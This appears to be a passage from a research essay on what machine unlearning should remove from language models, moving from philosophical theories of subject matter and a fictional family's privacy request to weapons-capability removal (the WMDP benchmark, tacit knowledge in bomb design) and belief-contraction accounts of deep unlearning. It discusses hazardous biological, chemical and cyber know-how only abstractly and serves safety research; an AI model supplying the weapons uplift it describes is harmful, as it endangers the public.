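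Between these extremes, a remainder can have a truth value in some worlds and not in others. Wittgenstein asked what is left if we subtract the fact that a man's arm goes up from the fact that he raises it. The usual answer is that he tries to raise it. Yablo objects that a man could try while a gust of wind lifted his arm, so trying and the arm's going up do not together guarantee that he raised it. Trying effectively would guarantee it, but that already implies that the arm goes up. In worlds where the arm stays down, the remainder is false if the man is dead, but most likely has no truth value if he is alive and tries and fails.

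"Xavier knows that Camila has a child" seems similar. Subtracting the fact that she has a child should leave whatever else knowledge requires. If Xavier has never considered the matter, this remainder is false. Yablo suggests that a belief can sometimes fall short of knowledge only because it is false, in which case the remainder would be true. Many cases in between are unclear. A developer who wants to keep some of the sentence's content needs a substitute, but the obvious one, "Xavier believes that Camila has a child", reveals almost as much as the original.

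### What remains of a whole body of knowledge

Requests for an AI to forget something often concern a whole body of knowledge rather than one sentence. Yablo developed his account in a dispute over whether physics could do without mathematical objects. Mark Colyvan had suggested that taking the mathematics out of a physical theory might be like taking the hobbits out of *The Lord of the Rings*. Yablo accepts that nothing usable is left of the story without the hobbits, but argues that removing the mathematics from a physical theory sometimes does leave something usable.

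His test case is the hypothesis that the number of new stars in the nth millennium after a certain date was proportional to 1/2ⁿ. Suppose we subtract the claim that numbers exist. In a world without numbers, the remainder is true if each millennium produced twice as many new stars as the next, and false otherwise. We can say "twice as many" without treating the number two as an object, so the physical content remains.

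Quantum mechanics is harder, because nobody knows how to state it without abstract mathematical spaces. Yablo replies that our inability to describe something without mathematics does not show that it depends on mathematics. His definition gives a remainder by assigning truth values to worlds, so the remainder can exist even if nobody can express it. That may be enough for a philosopher of physics, but engineers assemble retain sets from texts, so they cannot include a remainder that nobody can write down.

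Yablo also offers a positive route, which starts from the subject someone wants to keep. The part of A that concerns a subject m is true in a world if A could be made true there without changing anything about m:

$$A/m=\{w: A\text{ is true in some world that is like }w\text{ with respect to }m\}$$

For example, "Camila is a married mother" has a part about whether she is married, which is true in every world where she is married. If m is everything except whether she has a child, taking the part about m is the same operation as Lin and Reiter's forgetting of a symbol in logic. It always gives a result, but it can remove more than subtraction would. "If Camila has a child, she is married" doesn't imply that she has a child, so there is nothing to subtract. But the positive route removes all of the sentence's content, because we can always make the sentence true by supposing that she is childless.

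The details of subtraction remain in dispute. Felka (2018), in *Comments on Stephen Yablo's aboutness*, doubts that Yablo's later version succeeds in its most basic intended use, explaining why sentences with false presuppositions can differ in whether they seem true. Developers therefore have reason to be cautious about difficult remainders, but this doubt hardly affects removing one half of an "and" sentence.

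### Hawke's objections to Yablo

"Jane is a lawyer" and "Jane is an accountant" are both entirely about Jane's profession, and "Jane is a lawyer or Jane is an accountant" seems to be too. Hawke shows that Yablo's theory does not guarantee that "p or q" is entirely about a subject when p and q both are. Suppose a subject has the members p, q, not p and not q. Both p and q are entirely about it. But "p or q" has the falsemaker "not p together with not q", which none of the four members implies, so "p or q" is not entirely about that subject.

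For the same reason, the subject matter of "p and q" does not include that of "p or q". This would leave a gap in a removal request, because a model that had to forget that Camila has a child and is a dentist would lose both halves but could keep "Camila has a child or is a dentist". Anyone who then learned that she is not a dentist could conclude that she has a child.

Hawke also objects that Yablo's theory gives logically equivalent sentences the same subject matter. "The Danube flows through Vienna" would be about the same thing as "The Danube flows through Vienna, and Camila either has diabetes or does not". Another problem is that a sentence such as "Either Trump won or he didn't" would be partly about everything, because any simple fact is enough to guarantee it and so counts as one of its truthmakers.

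Yablo has a partial reply. Hawke says Yablo seems to regard the result about equivalent sentences as a cost, and wavers between his theory and a variant that draws on work by Bas van Fraassen. In the variant, we build up truthmakers clause by clause. The truthmakers of "p and (q or not q)" are then "p together with q" and "p together with not q", which differ from p. The sentence "p or not p" is then only about p. The objections about "or" still apply, and adding "Tully is Tully" to a sentence still makes no difference to its subject matter.

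Another defence is to distinguish what a sentence is about from the conversations it is relevant to. Yablo holds that "It is red or green" is relevant to what colour a thing is but is not, in his sense, about what colour it is. Much of Hawke's evidence consists of judgements about relevance, and Hawke accepts that a defender could dismiss some of them as misleading.

For the purpose of removal, Yablo's original theory seems right not to count the sentence about the Danube and diabetes as knowledge about Camila, because nobody could learn anything about her health from it. The gap involving "or" is a more serious objection, because what remains after removal can be informative.

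### Subject matter as a set of issues

Hawke's own theory closes that gap. An issue is a relation together with the things it may or may not hold between, such as whether Wyatt is a child of Camila. The subject matter of a sentence is a set of issues. Negation leaves the set unchanged, and both "and" and "or" pool the sets of the sentences they join:

$$S(\neg p)=S(p),\qquad S(p\land q)=S(p\lor q)=S(p)\cup S(q)$$

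"p and q" implies "p or q", and on the theory of issues the two have the same subject matter. "p or q" therefore counts as part of "p and q", and a request to forget "p and q" covers it. "p or q" is still not part of p, because it raises an additional issue. Order matters within an issue, so whether Jane is the mother of Beth and whether Beth is the mother of Jane are different subjects. Fine's theory also passes all of Hawke's tests, but Hawke tentatively prefers the theory of issues, partly because it is odd to say that "Jane is a lawyer" is about an impossible situation in which she both is and is not a lawyer.

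For Hawke, the subject of Camila includes every issue that involves her or a part of her. "Camila's child is Wyatt" is therefore entirely about Camila and also entirely about Wyatt, although under Perry's rule it was entirely about neither. A request to forget everything entirely about Camila now covers her relationships, as she would expect. But limiting the request to what is entirely about her no longer protects Wyatt, who may want the model to keep the fact.

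The theory can also help with sentences that describe a person without naming them. Hawke suggests that a name can contribute both a person and a role. "Clark Kent is late" and "Superman is late" then share the issue of whether that man is late, but each adds an issue about a different role. A description can also work this way when a speaker uses it to refer to a particular person. "The leadership writer born in Taipei won a prize" would then be about Hsiao Yun-Hwa if the speaker meant her, but not if the speaker meant only that whoever fits the description won a prize. A text in a forget set may not show which the writer meant.

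### A truth set plus a topic

In Berto and Hawke's theory, the content of a sentence has two components, the set of worlds in which it is true and its topic. Hawke and colleagues argue more generally that neither truth conditions nor topic determines the other. Topic does not determine truth conditions, for example, because "Jane is a lawyer" and "Jane is not a lawyer" have the same topic but opposite truth conditions.

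In the other direction, they rely on three assumptions: logically equivalent sentences have the same truth conditions, an "and" sentence includes the topics of both halves, and a valid conclusion can introduce a new topic. Let p be "Camila has a child" and let r be "Camila has a child or Xavier has diabetes". Since p implies r, "p and r" is true in exactly the same circumstances as p. But unlike p, it is partly about Xavier's health.

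The separate topic solves the problem of necessary truths. The topic of "91 is not prime" is 91 and being prime, so Camila's request does not cover it, but a request about the factors of 91 can. Similarly, a request about a cipher can cover a mathematical shortcut for breaking that cipher without covering the rest of mathematics.

However, topic alone would be a poor guide to removal. The sentence "p and r" is partly about Xavier's health but contains no information about whether he is ill. If a developer deleted every sentence that touched on Xavier's health at his request, the model would lose the fact that Camila has a child, with no benefit to Xavier. The developer should look for informative parts within the requested topic, and this sentence has none.

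Many facts are stated using "every" or "some", words that the simplest versions of these theories don't cover. *First-order aboutness theory* (2025) proposes to reduce the subject matter of sentences with these words to that of sentences without them. On one natural version of this idea, the subject matter of "Everyone in the family committed fraud" would combine the questions of whether Camila did, whether Xavier did, and so on. The sentence would then be partly about Camila, as it should be.

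If "Camila committed fraud" is part of the sentence about everyone in the family, then immanent closure implies that whoever knows the general fact also knows the fact about Camila. But someone might know the general fact without ever having heard of her. *First-order aboutness theory* ends up with a modified version of immanent closure, and examples like this suggest why one might be needed.

If "Camila has a child" combines the issues of whether Wyatt is her child, whether Beth is, and so on, it is not part of "Camila's child is Wyatt", just as "p or q" is not part of p. A request to forget only "Camila has a child" and its parts could then leave "Camila's child is Wyatt" in place. Camila can avoid this by naming the subject of who her children are instead of a sentence. That subject includes the issue of whether Wyatt is her child, so the request covers the sentence naming him.

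### From sentences to a model's knowledge

Philosophers built these theories for language, where grammar shows how a sentence divides into clauses. To apply them to a model, we have to assume that its knowledge also divides into items with the content of sentences. The parameters do not contain such items, so researchers have to obtain them from the model's outputs, as Kim and colleagues do. The subject–relation–object triples they record are very close to Hawke's issues.

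We also have to choose which facts count as simple. "Camila is a widow" might be a single fact, or it might combine a marriage with a death. If we treat it as a single fact, a request to forget the death may remove the marriage too. Hawke's theory permits either choice, because it allows even a grammatically simple sentence to raise several issues.

Immanent closure is a further assumption. It may be reasonable for people, but language models can encode facts that they fail to recall when asked, as Calderon and colleagues found. A model might therefore repeat that Camila is a dentist with one child and still fail to answer whether she has children. A developer who asked only about children would wrongly conclude that the model had forgotten. Even when the target can be separated on paper from the content to be kept, removing it from the model may damage that content, because the model may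 use many of the same parameters for both.

### Which parts Camila's request covers

If Camila wants a model to forget who her children are, the target is the set of issues about whether each person is her child. "Camila's child is Wyatt" addresses one of these issues, so the model must forget it. "Camila is married to Xavier" addresses only whether they are married, and "Wyatt's father is Xavier" addresses only whether Xavier is Wyatt's father. The model can keep both of these facts, whereas the strict information standard would require it to forget one.

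Suppose a model learned from the sentence "Camila's husband Xavier is Wyatt's father" that Camila is married to Xavier and that Xavier is Wyatt's father. A request to forget everything about Camila covers the first fact but not the second, so the developer can remove the marriage and keep "Xavier is Wyatt's father".

Under the narrower request, the model keeps the marriage and the identity of Wyatt's father. Joining these two facts with "and" does not produce a sentence that has "Camila's child is Wyatt" as a part, because neither is about whether Wyatt is Camila's child. The model would fully comply with her request, yet anyone who asked it for both facts could make a good guess at her child's name.

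## The target as an ability to cause harm

On the fifth view, the target is an ability, and a piece of knowledge belongs to it if it helps someone do the harmful thing, whatever its topic. For example, a government that fears a biological attack needs to know whether someone could use a model to carry it out, and has little reason to care what the model's sentences are about. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes unlearning as a way to remove capabilities that could help malicious users make weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

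One way to measure a model's contribution is to compare a person's chances with and without it:

$$\text{uplift}=\Pr[\text{success}\mid\text{with the model}]-\Pr[\text{success}\mid\text{without it}]$$

Uplift depends on who is using the model. A model's explanation of how to do something does not help a specialist who already knows it or a beginner who cannot follow it. The target therefore depends on which users the developer is worried about.

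### Why "virology" is the wrong target

Making a model forget virology to prevent a biological attack would remove knowledge that doctors use to diagnose infections and researchers use to develop vaccines. It would also leave in place much of what an attacker would need to know, because knowledge of how to obtain equipment and materials and avoid attention belongs largely to commerce, engineering and law.

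*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) starts instead from what an attacker would have to do. Its model of a biological attack runs from the first idea through design, construction and testing to release. Its chemical model includes buying materials and transporting the product undetected. The paper also covers past weapons programmes, which are as much a matter of history as of biology.

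Even so, their unlearning method removed something close to a topic. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it lowered the score on introductory virology questions from 52 to 23 per cent, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The model's score in college biology stayed at about 65 per cent. They had wanted to preserve introductory virology and report its loss as a failure of precision.

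### Knowing how and knowing facts

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) argued that an ability does not consist of facts. If it did, a developer could in principle list the facts to remove. Ryle imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it.

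Further instructions about when to use each maxim would only add more maxims to apply. Ryle illustrates this with a pupil who understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but does not see that one follows from the other. The teacher adds a new premise, that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too but still does not see that the conclusion follows. Another premise of the same kind will not help, so Ryle concludes that knowing a rule of inference is being able to reason in a certain way rather than having an extra piece of information.

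He adds that a person may perform well without ever having encountered the relevant facts. If he is right, a list of facts can mislead a developer about whether a model can help an attacker. A model might be able to state every fact on the list and still be of no practical use. It might also give an attacker good advice after losing all of those facts, much as a strong chess player may never have put a maxim into words.

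Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the opposite position in 2001. Bzdak (2008), in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, quotes their analysis of "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle". The sentence is true if there is "some contextually relevant way w" such that Hannah knows that w is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and she thinks of this in a practical manner. Leaving the practical condition aside for a moment, we can write the analysis for any activity F as

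$$\text{knows how to }F\iff\exists w\;\text{knows that }w\text{ is a way to }F$$

On this account, the developer can list what the model should forget, but the list must include every method of causing the harm. Knowing one method is enough for the model to have the ability, so if there are 100 methods and the developer removes 99, the ability remains.

The practical condition is meant to answer an obvious counterexample. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and tells a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil then knows that this is a way to swim, but would still drown in deep water. Stanley and Williamson can reply that the pupil does not know this fact in the practical manner. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that this reply cannot solve the problem, and other critics suspect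 that "practical" just brings in know-how under another name.

The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the condition by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations a particular system can already perform. Similarly, someone represents a task practically if they represent it as a series of steps, each of which they can carry out. A written laboratory procedure might therefore give an ability to a trained technician but not to a beginner, who would be like the pupil watching the swimmer.

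A developer may therefore need to treat two texts about the same method differently. A history book may report that a group succeeded with a method, while a manual may break that method into steps. Both convey that the method works, but only the manual is likely to let a reader use it. Ryle and his opponents disagree about what know-how is, but on either view, testing whether a model can state facts is not enough to show what it enables people to do.

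### Tacit knowledge in weapons design

Weapons programmes give some historical evidence of how much of an ability people can write down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) studied the development and spread of nuclear weapons and the recollections of their designers. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols". Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have not formulated this way and perhaps cannot.

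Physicists on the wartime Manhattan Project at first expected producing the nuclear material to be the main difficulty and turning it into a bomb to be relatively easy. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller against joining the Los Alamos laboratory because the design work would be too easy. The laboratory eventually grew to several thousand people, and many of them worked on engineering problems that were harder than the physicists had expected.

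MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense have been uninvented. Even if the documents survived, anyone who wanted to build the weapons again would have to reinvent part of the work. If so, some of the ability was never in the documents, and a model trained on them may never have acquired it, in which case a developer would not need to remove it.

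This is only partly reassuring, because knowledge that nobody has written down may still be possible to write down. A model trained on thousands of accounts of failed experiments might be able to explain why another one failed, a skill that practitioners usually learn from experience or from colleagues. Such advice could help an attacker more than any textbook fact. Li, Pan and colleagues say that their biology questions cover some tacit knowledge, such as laboratory troubleshooting. By MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition, a question with a written answer tests explicit knowledge, so these questions can cover only skills that someone has already put into words.

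The nuclear evidence also concerns very large state programmes, and other fields may depend less on personal skill. In computer security, according to Li, Pan and colleagues, skilled people can take years to find a weakness in an important system and write code to exploit it. Once someone has packaged that code in a tool, much less skilled people can use it.

A related objection to testing knowledge at all is that an attacker's real obstacle is getting equipment and materials. Li, Pan and colleagues reply that automated and outsourced laboratories may lower this obstacle, and that some knowledge helps people get around it. They add that knowledge of a more dangerous agent can raise the expected damage even if other obstacles remain. These are reasons to keep knowledge within the target, but they do not establish how much that knowledge increases an attacker's ability to cause harm.

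### How WMDP measures hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 4,157 multiple-choice questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on computer security and 412 on chemistry. It cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants first worked out how a model might assist an attack, then wrote questions that an attacker might need to answer. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

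WMDP leaves out questions about the most dangerous knowledge, because a public list of them with answers would have helped attackers. It therefore sorts knowledge into three levels. The first is general science, such as the function of mitochondria, which a model should keep. The third is the hazard itself, such as instructions for making a weapon. WMDP tests the level in between, which includes expert virology and the skills that precede research into software weaknesses.

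A question qualified if it concerned a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the hazard. A precursor is earlier research that more dangerous work builds on. In chemistry, where questions on the same topic vary widely in how hazardous they are, the researchers chose neighbours close to the boundary of what was too sensitive. A cyberweapon has several components, so they asked about those used mainly in attacks. Experts then removed any question they considered sensitive. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers assessed the set against American export controls.

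So WMDP deliberately measures knowledge adjacent to the target. To conclude from a low score that a model is safe, we have to assume that the model has also lost the hazardous facts and that it can't help an attacker without them.

Li, Pan and colleagues tested the first assumption with 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is fairly good evidence that the public questions can stand in for more dangerous ones of the same type, though it comes from only two models and one unlearning method.

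The second assumption is harder to test, because the withheld items are also questions about facts. Li, Pan and colleagues accept that a model with a high score may be unable to combine its knowledge into the sequence of steps a weapon requires, but they think a low score probably indicates that a model lacks the necessary knowledge. Ryle's chess players give some reason to doubt this too, since a model might fail the questions and still be good at diagnosing problems a user describes.

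Researchers still use WMDP this way. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) takes its forget set from the papers and documents supplied with the benchmark and measures forgetting by accuracy on the biology and computer-security questions.

The unlearning method that Li, Pan and colleagues developed alongside the questions, called CUT, comes closer to aiming at an ability. It tells the original model that it is a novice in some field, then that it is an expert, and compares the resulting internal states:

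$$h=M(\text{novice prompt})-M(\text{expert prompt})$$

M gives the model's internal state for a prompt, and h is the direction from expert to novice. Training pushes the model's states in this direction on texts from the forget set, while a second term keeps its states on ordinary text close to the originals. But somebody has to name the field, and the researchers did this with keywords such as "bioterrorism" and "penetration testing". Their forget set for biology consisted of the papers they had used to write the questions. In practice, a topic and a list of documents still specified the target.

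### Grading data by the ability it gives

For computer security, Li, Pan and colleagues selected the forget set in a way that fits the ability view better. They searched GitHub for keywords, then had another language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 on whether it contained enough technical detail for a user to carry out an attack. They kept passages that scored at least 9. Passages that only discussed attacks were not supposed to qualify.

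A developer could grade biological data on the same principle. A newspaper report of an outbreak and a detailed laboratory record may concern the same virus but differ greatly in what they would enable a model's user to do. If C(D) is the probability that a particular user succeeds with a model trained on the data D, the grade of a further document d is

$$g(d\mid D)=C(D\cup\{d\})-C(D)$$

Like the memorization score, this compares training with and without one document, but it measures what a user can achieve instead of whether the model reproduces an answer.

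Grading documents separately is also a problem under this formula, because a document's grade can depend on which other documents are available. Suppose an attacker needs two pieces of information, each found in a different document. The chance of success is 0 with either document alone and 30 per cent with both, so each document's grade is 0 if the other is absent and 0.3 if it is present. Li, Pan and colleagues instructed their rating model to reject a passage that did not contain enough detail "by itself", so a rater who followed their instructions would reject both documents.

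No one can measure C directly for a weapon either, because that would mean letting people try to build one. A developer has to rely on expert judgement or on safer tasks that resemble the dangerous one, which brings back the problem of proxies.

### The dual-use objection

Many people doubt that any target of this kind can work. They argue that the same abilities can do both harm and good, so a developer who removed the harmful ability would also remove the useful one. A programmer who writes secure code has to understand how attackers break insecure code. A doctor who chooses a safe dose needs to know which doses are dangerous. Emotional support requires an understanding of people's vulnerabilities that a manipulator could exploit. More generally, a model that follows instructions well will also follow a malicious user's instructions well.

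Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, explain why abilities are so hard to isolate. They treat knowledge as fairly localised information, whereas a capability emerges when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, possibly from different fields. Each piece may be harmless. They consider the influence of particular training examples easiest to remove, followed by general knowledge spread over many examples. They consider it harder to remove knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts, or capabilities that can't be traced to particular examples. Bogen and colleagues similarly say that a developer can exclude a specific paper on designing viruses from the training data, but cannot use removal to target a general pattern such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule.

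Removal may also make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues point out that a model that has lost its detailed understanding of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them in new situations. They expect developers to revise the target repeatedly as they discover new ways a harmful capability can appear. They conclude that unlearning is promising for removing identifiable data, but that controlling capabilities will require other methods.

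### Narrow, rare and late-stage knowledge

The examples show that harmful and useful abilities overlap a great deal, but not that they overlap completely. Suppose useful work requires the pieces of knowledge a, b and c, while the harmful task requires a, b and d. A developer can then prevent the harm by removing d, without affecting the useful work.

There may be several routes to the same harm, as Stanley and Williamson's "some way" suggests. Let G be everything the useful work requires, and let R₁, …, Rₙ be the routes, each of which is a set of pieces that together suffice for the harm. The developer needs to remove a set X that contains nothing from G and at least one piece from every route. Such a set exists exactly when

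$$R_i\not\subseteq G\quad\text{for every }i$$

If some route requires only b and c, the developer cannot block it without losing the useful work, which also requires both pieces. Otherwise, the developer can remove whatever each route requires beyond G. This assumes that the model cannot infer the missing piece from what it retains, which some critics of unlearning reject.

The best candidates for removal are pieces of knowledge that almost nobody needs for legitimate work. It helps if the knowledge is also rare, because a developer is then more likely to find every document that contains it. Knowledge from the late stages of a project is especially promising, since different routes may all require it and general scientific education is less likely to cover it. The engineering problems at Los Alamos suggest that these stages can be difficult even for excellent scientists.

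Li, Pan and colleagues make a version of this case for biology, where they believe some knowledge is primarily offensive. Their example is the history of biological weapons programmes, which they say a model could lose without much effect on its knowledge of countermeasures or general biology. They make no such claim for computer security, where most knowledge serves both attackers and defenders. For chemistry, they built a test but did not attempt unlearning because they were unsure the benefits would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

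The historical example is weaker than it looks, since history may be easy to remove partly because it contributes little to an attacker's chances of success. A stronger example would be knowledge that matters a great deal to an attacker and very little to anyone else, but researchers who have found such knowledge cannot responsibly publish it.

Li, Pan and colleagues also include some knowledge that clearly has good uses. Viral vectors, which are viruses modified to carry genes into cells, are important for gene therapy, but the paper includes knowledge about them because its writers think the general public would gain little from it. Here G depends on whose useful work counts. For researchers, they propose structured access, in which the developer gives the public the unlearned model and lets approved users work with the original. Barez and colleagues also favour controls that depend on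 the context, so the two groups are closer on policy than their views of unlearning suggest.

Part of their disagreement is factual. One question is whether an attacker could cause a particular harm using only knowledge that useful work in the field also requires. The answer may be yes for most cyberattacks and no for some biological attacks. Two other questions are how much the need for tacit skill still limits attackers and how much a model can replace that skill.

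The disagreement also concerns whether "capability" means a general skill or success at a particular harmful task. A trained driver without a car key still knows how to drive but cannot drive away. If capability means the general skill, the sceptics are right that unlearning one late-stage fact leaves it intact. If it means success at the task, a model that lacks an essential fact has lost it. The second meaning better fits the fear of an attack, because a government can accept a model that is good at biology if nobody can use it to complete a weapon. But a developer who adopts this meaning can claim only to have blocked the known routes.

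### Which family facts could do harm

None of the three facts about the Flores and Ross family is harmful in itself, and the model could keep them all if nobody meant Camila or her child any harm. But suppose a man who has threatened Camila wants to find out who her child is. He could learn it from the sentence naming Wyatt, or infer it less certainly from the marriage and the identity of Wyatt's father. To prevent this, the model must forget the sentence about Wyatt and at least one of the other two facts.

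When the target was a question, nothing determined which of those two facts the model should forget. Here the choice depends on what the man already knows. If he knows that Camila is married to Xavier, making the model forget the marriage would not protect her, so the model has to forget who Wyatt's father is. But Wyatt's school may need that fact to reach his father in an emergency.

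## Whether knowledge from which the target can be inferred must go too

The facts about whom Camila married and who Wyatt's father is together suggest that Wyatt is her child. A model can keep both facts if the target is only what certain sentences say, but it must forget one of them if the target is a question it should no longer be able to answer. To choose between these results, we need to define exactly what follows from a set of facts and how much a model must forget before the target no longer follows.

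### Every route to the target

Wu and colleagues, who invented the family, gave such an account in October 2024. They start from a set K of facts that the model knows and a set R of rules, each of which derives one fact from others. The inferential closure Ω(K, R) is the smallest set that contains K and everything the rules can derive from the set's own members, so it includes facts that take several steps to reach. If a method removes the set of facts U, it deeply unlearns the target k when

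$$k\notin\Omega(K\setminus U,\,R)$$

Unlearning is superficial if the model loses the target but the rules can still derive it from what the model keeps.

Suppose the model also knows that Wyatt's mother is Camila, and that there are only two rules:

$$\text{the mother of }Y\text{ is }X\;\Rightarrow\;\text{a child of }X\text{ is }Y$$

$$\text{the husband of }X\text{ is }Z\;\text{ and the father of }Y\text{ is }Z\;\Rightarrow\;\text{a child of }X\text{ is }Y$$

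The target then follows from the mother fact alone, or from the marriage and the father fact together. Deep unlearning has to remove the target, the mother fact, and either the marriage or the father fact. Both choices are minimal, meaning that putting back any removed fact would make the target derivable again.

Wu and colleagues score a method by comparing U with whichever minimal removal U* it comes closest to completing:

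$$\text{recall}=\max_{U^*}\frac{|U\cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

A second score, accuracy, is the share of the facts outside U* that the model keeps.

| Facts removed | Recall | Accuracy | Can the rules still derive the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1/3 | 1 | yes |
| Target and mother fact | 2/3 | 1 | yes |
| Target, mother fact and marriage | 1 | 1 | no |
| Target, mother fact and father fact | 1 | 1 | no |
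| All four | 1 | 0 | no |

The accuracy in the last row is so low only because the example is tiny and a single fact lies outside U*.

At a recall of 2/3, anyone who can apply the second rule can still infer the target. Every recall below 1 leaves at least one such route open, because blocking all the routes would complete at least one minimal removal and give a recall of 1. Recall measures progress towards forgetting, and a model with a recall of 0.9 may protect Camila no better than one with a recall of 0.3.

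The full test set has 48 rules, and removals can become much larger because a removed fact may itself follow from others. If the model also knows that Xavier's wife is Camila, and a rule lets it infer a husband from a wife, removing the fact that Camila's husband is Xavier achieves nothing unless the fact about his wife is removed too. Forgetting a single relationship can require removing more than ten facts. Wu and colleagues' search algorithm found between 6 and 17 different minimal removals for more than half of the relationships.

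### Belief contraction

Logicians have studied this problem since the 1980s. They call it contraction, which means removing a belief from a set whose other beliefs may imply it. The standard model comes from *On the logic of theory change* by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985). Two of the three had previously worked on changes in legal codes, where repealing a provision has little effect if other provisions still imply it.

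The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains the model in terms of remainders. A remainder is a subset of the original beliefs that does not imply the rejected belief p, but would imply it if it contained any more of them. In the family example, one remainder contains only the marriage and the other only the father fact, so each is what survives one of the minimal removals. A selection function γ picks the best remainders, and the believer keeps whatever the chosen ones have in common:

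$$K\div p=\bigcap\gamma(K\perp p)$$

K ⊥ p is the set of all remainders. If γ selects one of the two remainders, the model keeps one fact. If γ selects both, the model loses all four facts, because the remainders have none in common. Selecting both avoids an arbitrary choice between the marriage fact and the father fact, but it removes the most facts.

Hansson's *Kernel contraction* (1994) generalised this approach. A kernel is a minimal set of beliefs that implies p, so the kernels in the example are the target alone, the mother fact alone, and the marriage together with the father fact. The believer gives up at least one member of every kernel. Hansson showed that all contractions based on remainders are kernel contractions, but some kernel contractions are not based on remainders.

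Some of these additional contractions remove more facts than necessary. Suppose the model's knowledge also includes the fact that Xavier's child is Wyatt, and the rules can use this in place of the father fact. The marriage then belongs to two kernels. A developer who handles each kernel separately might remove the father fact from one and the marriage from the other, although removing the marriage alone would have blocked both routes. Wu and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by choosing facts at random to block every route, then restoring any fact that can be put back without making the target derivable.

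Contraction theory also has a method for choosing between minimal removals. Gärdenfors proposed that beliefs differ in entrenchment, which is roughly how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation, and that a believer should give up the least entrenched first. A law of nature, for instance, should normally outrank a single observation. Writing ≤ for "is at most as entrenched as", two of his conditions are that a belief is never more entrenched than what it implies, and that at least one half of an "and" sentence is no more entrenched than the whole. If we treat the two family rules as part of the logic, these conditions give

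$$\text{mother fact}\le\text{target}$$

$$\text{marriage}\le\text{target}\quad\text{or}\quad\text{father fact}\le\text{target}$$

So no consistent ranking can place the mother fact above the target, or place both the marriage and the father fact above it. The conditions do not determine whether the marriage or the father fact ranks lower. A believer revising their own opinions can sensibly decide by how useful each fact is in inquiry. With a removal request, Camila, Xavier, and Wyatt's school may each rank the facts differently, and somebody has to decide whose ranking counts.

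A more worrying feature of the 1985 model is a principle called recovery, under which a believer who removes p and later adds it back regains everything they originally believed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal. They give up the belief that he is a criminal, so they must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. Later they learn that George is a shoplifter, which implies that he is a criminal. Recovery then requires them to believe again that he is a mass murderer.

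Recovery would undermine a removal request. Suppose a model forgets that Camila has a child, and so also forgets that her child is Wyatt. To satisfy recovery, it must have kept the conditional "If Camila has a child, her child is Wyatt". Anyone who had seen her pushing a pram could then tell the model that she has a child and get the name. Developers could test for this by supplying the general fact and asking for the specific one.

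Recovery holds when the set of beliefs includes everything that follows from it, because the conditional is then already in the set. It can fail for a belief base, which contains only what the believer holds independently. Beliefs derived from the base disappear when their support is removed. Wu and colleagues' set K can be a base, but it is hard to say what a language model's base is. One model may have learned the target and the mother fact separately, while another learned only the mother fact and works out the target when asked. Both would give the same answers until a developer removed the mother fact, and then only the second would lose the target.

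### What unlearning methods leave derivable

Wu and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They tried to remove 55 family relationships, one at a time. Gradient ascent could remove the target itself without much other damage. But no method reached a recall of 0.8 while keeping 80 per cent of the other facts. The highest accuracy at that recall was 0.77, from gradient ascent on a model with 7 billion parameters.

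Nearly a quarter of the other facts is a lot to lose to remove a single relationship, especially as the relationship can still be derived at a recall of 0.8. On the two larger models, gradient ascent preserved more than 80 per cent of biographical facts, such as jobs and birthplaces, but only about 60 per cent of family relationships. These models are now several generations old, but the study showed that a method can pass a direct test and fail this one.

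Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, replaced the fixed rules with a judge. Let G be what the model knows after unlearning, with a level of confidence attached to each fact, and let f(G, k) be how strongly a particular adversary can infer the target k from G. A method succeeds if

$$f(G,k)\le\gamma$$

for some chosen limit γ. This allows for evidence that falls short of proof. A model might no longer state that someone is a company's chief executive, but still know that she oversees its operations, attends board meetings and signs its decisions.

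One study tested unlearning on 200 facts that each of two models knew, drawn from a large database based partly on Wikipedia. After unlearning, the researchers collected related facts that the model still affirmed with enough confidence and that formed chains of up to three steps from the target's subject to its object. OpenAI's o4-mini then rated from 0 to 5 how well these facts supported the target. The effectiveness score is the proportional fall in this rating, so a drop from 4 to 3 scores 0.25.

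Taking the supporting facts into account lowered the score by at least 20 per cent in most of the tests, and by more than 30 per cent in over half. In one case the score fell from 0.181 to 0.010, so almost none of the apparent forgetting remained. The drop tended to be smaller where unlearning had badly damaged nearby knowledge, because the damage extended to the facts from which the target could be inferred. One version of the NPO algorithm did better, scoring 0.690 on the target alone and 0.585 with the supporting facts, and it left 94 per cent of answers to neighbouring questions unchanged.

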